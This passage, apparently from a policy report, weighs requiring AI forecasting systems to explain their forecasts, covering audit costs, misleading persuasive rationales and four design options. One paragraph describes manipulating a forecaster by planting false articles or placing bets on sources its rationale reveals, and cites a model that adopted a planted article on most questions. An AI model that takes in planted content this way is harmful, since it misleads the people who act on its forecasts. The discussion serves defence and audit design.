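The first objection to a requirement is the work it creates. Good rationales take people time to write, so some will forecast less or stop. For AI systems, a short summary adds little to what they already spend. The 15 highest-placed winners in the fall 2025 survey typically spent about $1.40 per question, mostly on work they would have done anyway. Reading the rationales is the larger burden. At one minute each, 51,000 comments would take a person about 850 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work. An organizer who requires rationales should therefore plan to read a sample or have a program pick out unusual ones.

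It is also hard to define what counts as a rationale. A strict rule could require a research report for every forecast, while a loose one would allow "I considered the base rate and recent news". One sensible limit is to ask only for material that bears directly on the forecasted number.

Opponents can also point to forecasts that people are happy to use without an explanation. Hardly anyone asks why there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, because weather services forecast every day and have a long record. Bare numbers can be informative even without a track record. A jump from 5% to 20% shows that something has changed, and a large gap between two forecasters shows where it is worth asking for reasons.

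However, a track record is reassuring only if the new question resembles the old ones. A system that has forecast 500 elections well may forecast poorly when the voting rules change. Many users also want to change the outcome, and they can't learn how from a probability alone. A party with a 60% chance of winning needs to know which voters are undecided, and why, to decide where to spend its advertising money. A paragraph of reasons may not be enough for this either. The party would do better to ask how likely it is to win under each spending plan, but AI's accuracy on such conditional questions is less certain.

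The most serious objection is that rationales could give people false confidence. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that "Experts and LLMs share a talent for plausible self-justification". In several experiments on AI advice, explanations made people follow wrong answers as well as right ones. A legal duty to give rationales could make this worse if officials treated the existence of a rationale as evidence that somebody had checked it. The duty could also backfire with skeptics, because people who suspect that an AI made up its number may conclude that it made up its reasons too.

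This is a good objection to requiring persuasive prose, but a much weaker one to requiring a log that only auditors see or a list of sources with each one's measured effect. Even a narrative would be less risky if the system's track record came before it and the rule required claims that readers can check.

Harford also points out that people often learn more from the process of forecasting than from the resulting number, just as students learn by drafting an essay and not by having a language model write it. An official who reads an AI's rationale has skipped that process, so requiring AI systems to give rationales can't solve this problem. An organization could ask its staff to make their own forecasts before they see the AI's, though this won't necessarily protect them from a persuasive rationale.

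Finally, rationales can reveal a system's methods to competitors, which worries its makers. Dhawka and colleagues left out details that their interviewees wanted to keep private. Manipulation may be a bigger danger. If a rationale shows that a system follows a particular website or a market with little money in it, someone can plant a false story or place a few large bets to move the forecast. The small forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues tested adopted a planted article on more than four fifths of the questions, so this could work well.

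The existing rules offer some ways around this. Metaculus delayed publication until the question had closed, and it can now inspect code in private. ICD 203 has analysts describe what affects a source's credibility, which they can do without naming the source. Delay is less useful for long-range questions, because a rationale kept secret until a question closes in 2040 won't help anyone who has to act before then.

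### Which kind of requirement suits which use

"Give a rationale" can mean at least four different things, and each suits a different reader.

| Design | Main readers | Best supported use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative with facts and assumptions | Users, other forecasters | Long-range questions | Can persuade without being faithful |
| Full log | Auditors | Investigating errors in public decisions | Far too long for most people |
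| Sources, with the effect of removing each | Auditors, people affected | Public decisions that someone disputes | Expensive, and misses facts that appear in several sources |
| Track record alone | Everyone | Routine forecasts | Takes many resolved questions to build |

For long-range questions, a narrative is the best available option, although the support for it comes more from argument than from experiments. It should give the main assumptions as numbers, so that readers can substitute their own, and name developments to expect along the way. For example, a system that forecasts a 20% chance of some event by 2040 could add what it expects by the end of 2028 if that forecast is right. These shorter forecasts will resolve soon enough to score, and they would gradually provide the track record that readers lack at first, when they have to rely on the rationale instead. A system that does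 well on them could still be wrong about 2040.

When a government or a bank acts on an AI forecast, it should always keep the full log, because storage is cheap and nobody knows in advance which decision someone will dispute. Testing a forecast by removing sources one at a time costs more. In the audit of the budget forecast, this test took 100 runs, 20 for each of five sets of documents. One of the makers whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed paid about $1 per question. At that rate, the test would cost $100 per forecast, or $30,000 for a tournament of 300 questions. This is probably an overestimate, since the system would already have done its searches, but $30,000 is more than half the prize pool for spring 2026.

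Testing a random sample is much cheaper. An auditor could check 15 of the 300 forecasts for $1,500. If one rationale in ten leaves out a source that strongly affected the forecast, the sample has a 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, chance of including at least one of them. Makers who know their forecasts might be tested have a reason to keep their rationales honest, which they lack if they only have to post some text. Ablation can reveal influences that readers would never find in a rationale, but nobody has yet tested whether officials make better decisions when they get these results.

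For routine forecasts, a track record is enough, and the evidence for relying on it is the strongest of the four. In Metaculus's tournaments, choosing bots by their past scores improved the combined forecast far more than having models read each other's rationales did in separate experiments. An organization can still ask for reasons when a forecast suddenly moves or differs sharply from the others, which is also when bot makers tend to look at their own logs. Similarly, ICD 203 requires analysts to note any change in their judgments in daily reports, but it doesn't require them to confirm that the rest are the same. A supermarket that gets 10,000 sales forecasts every morning could ask for an explanation only of the few that have doubled overnight.
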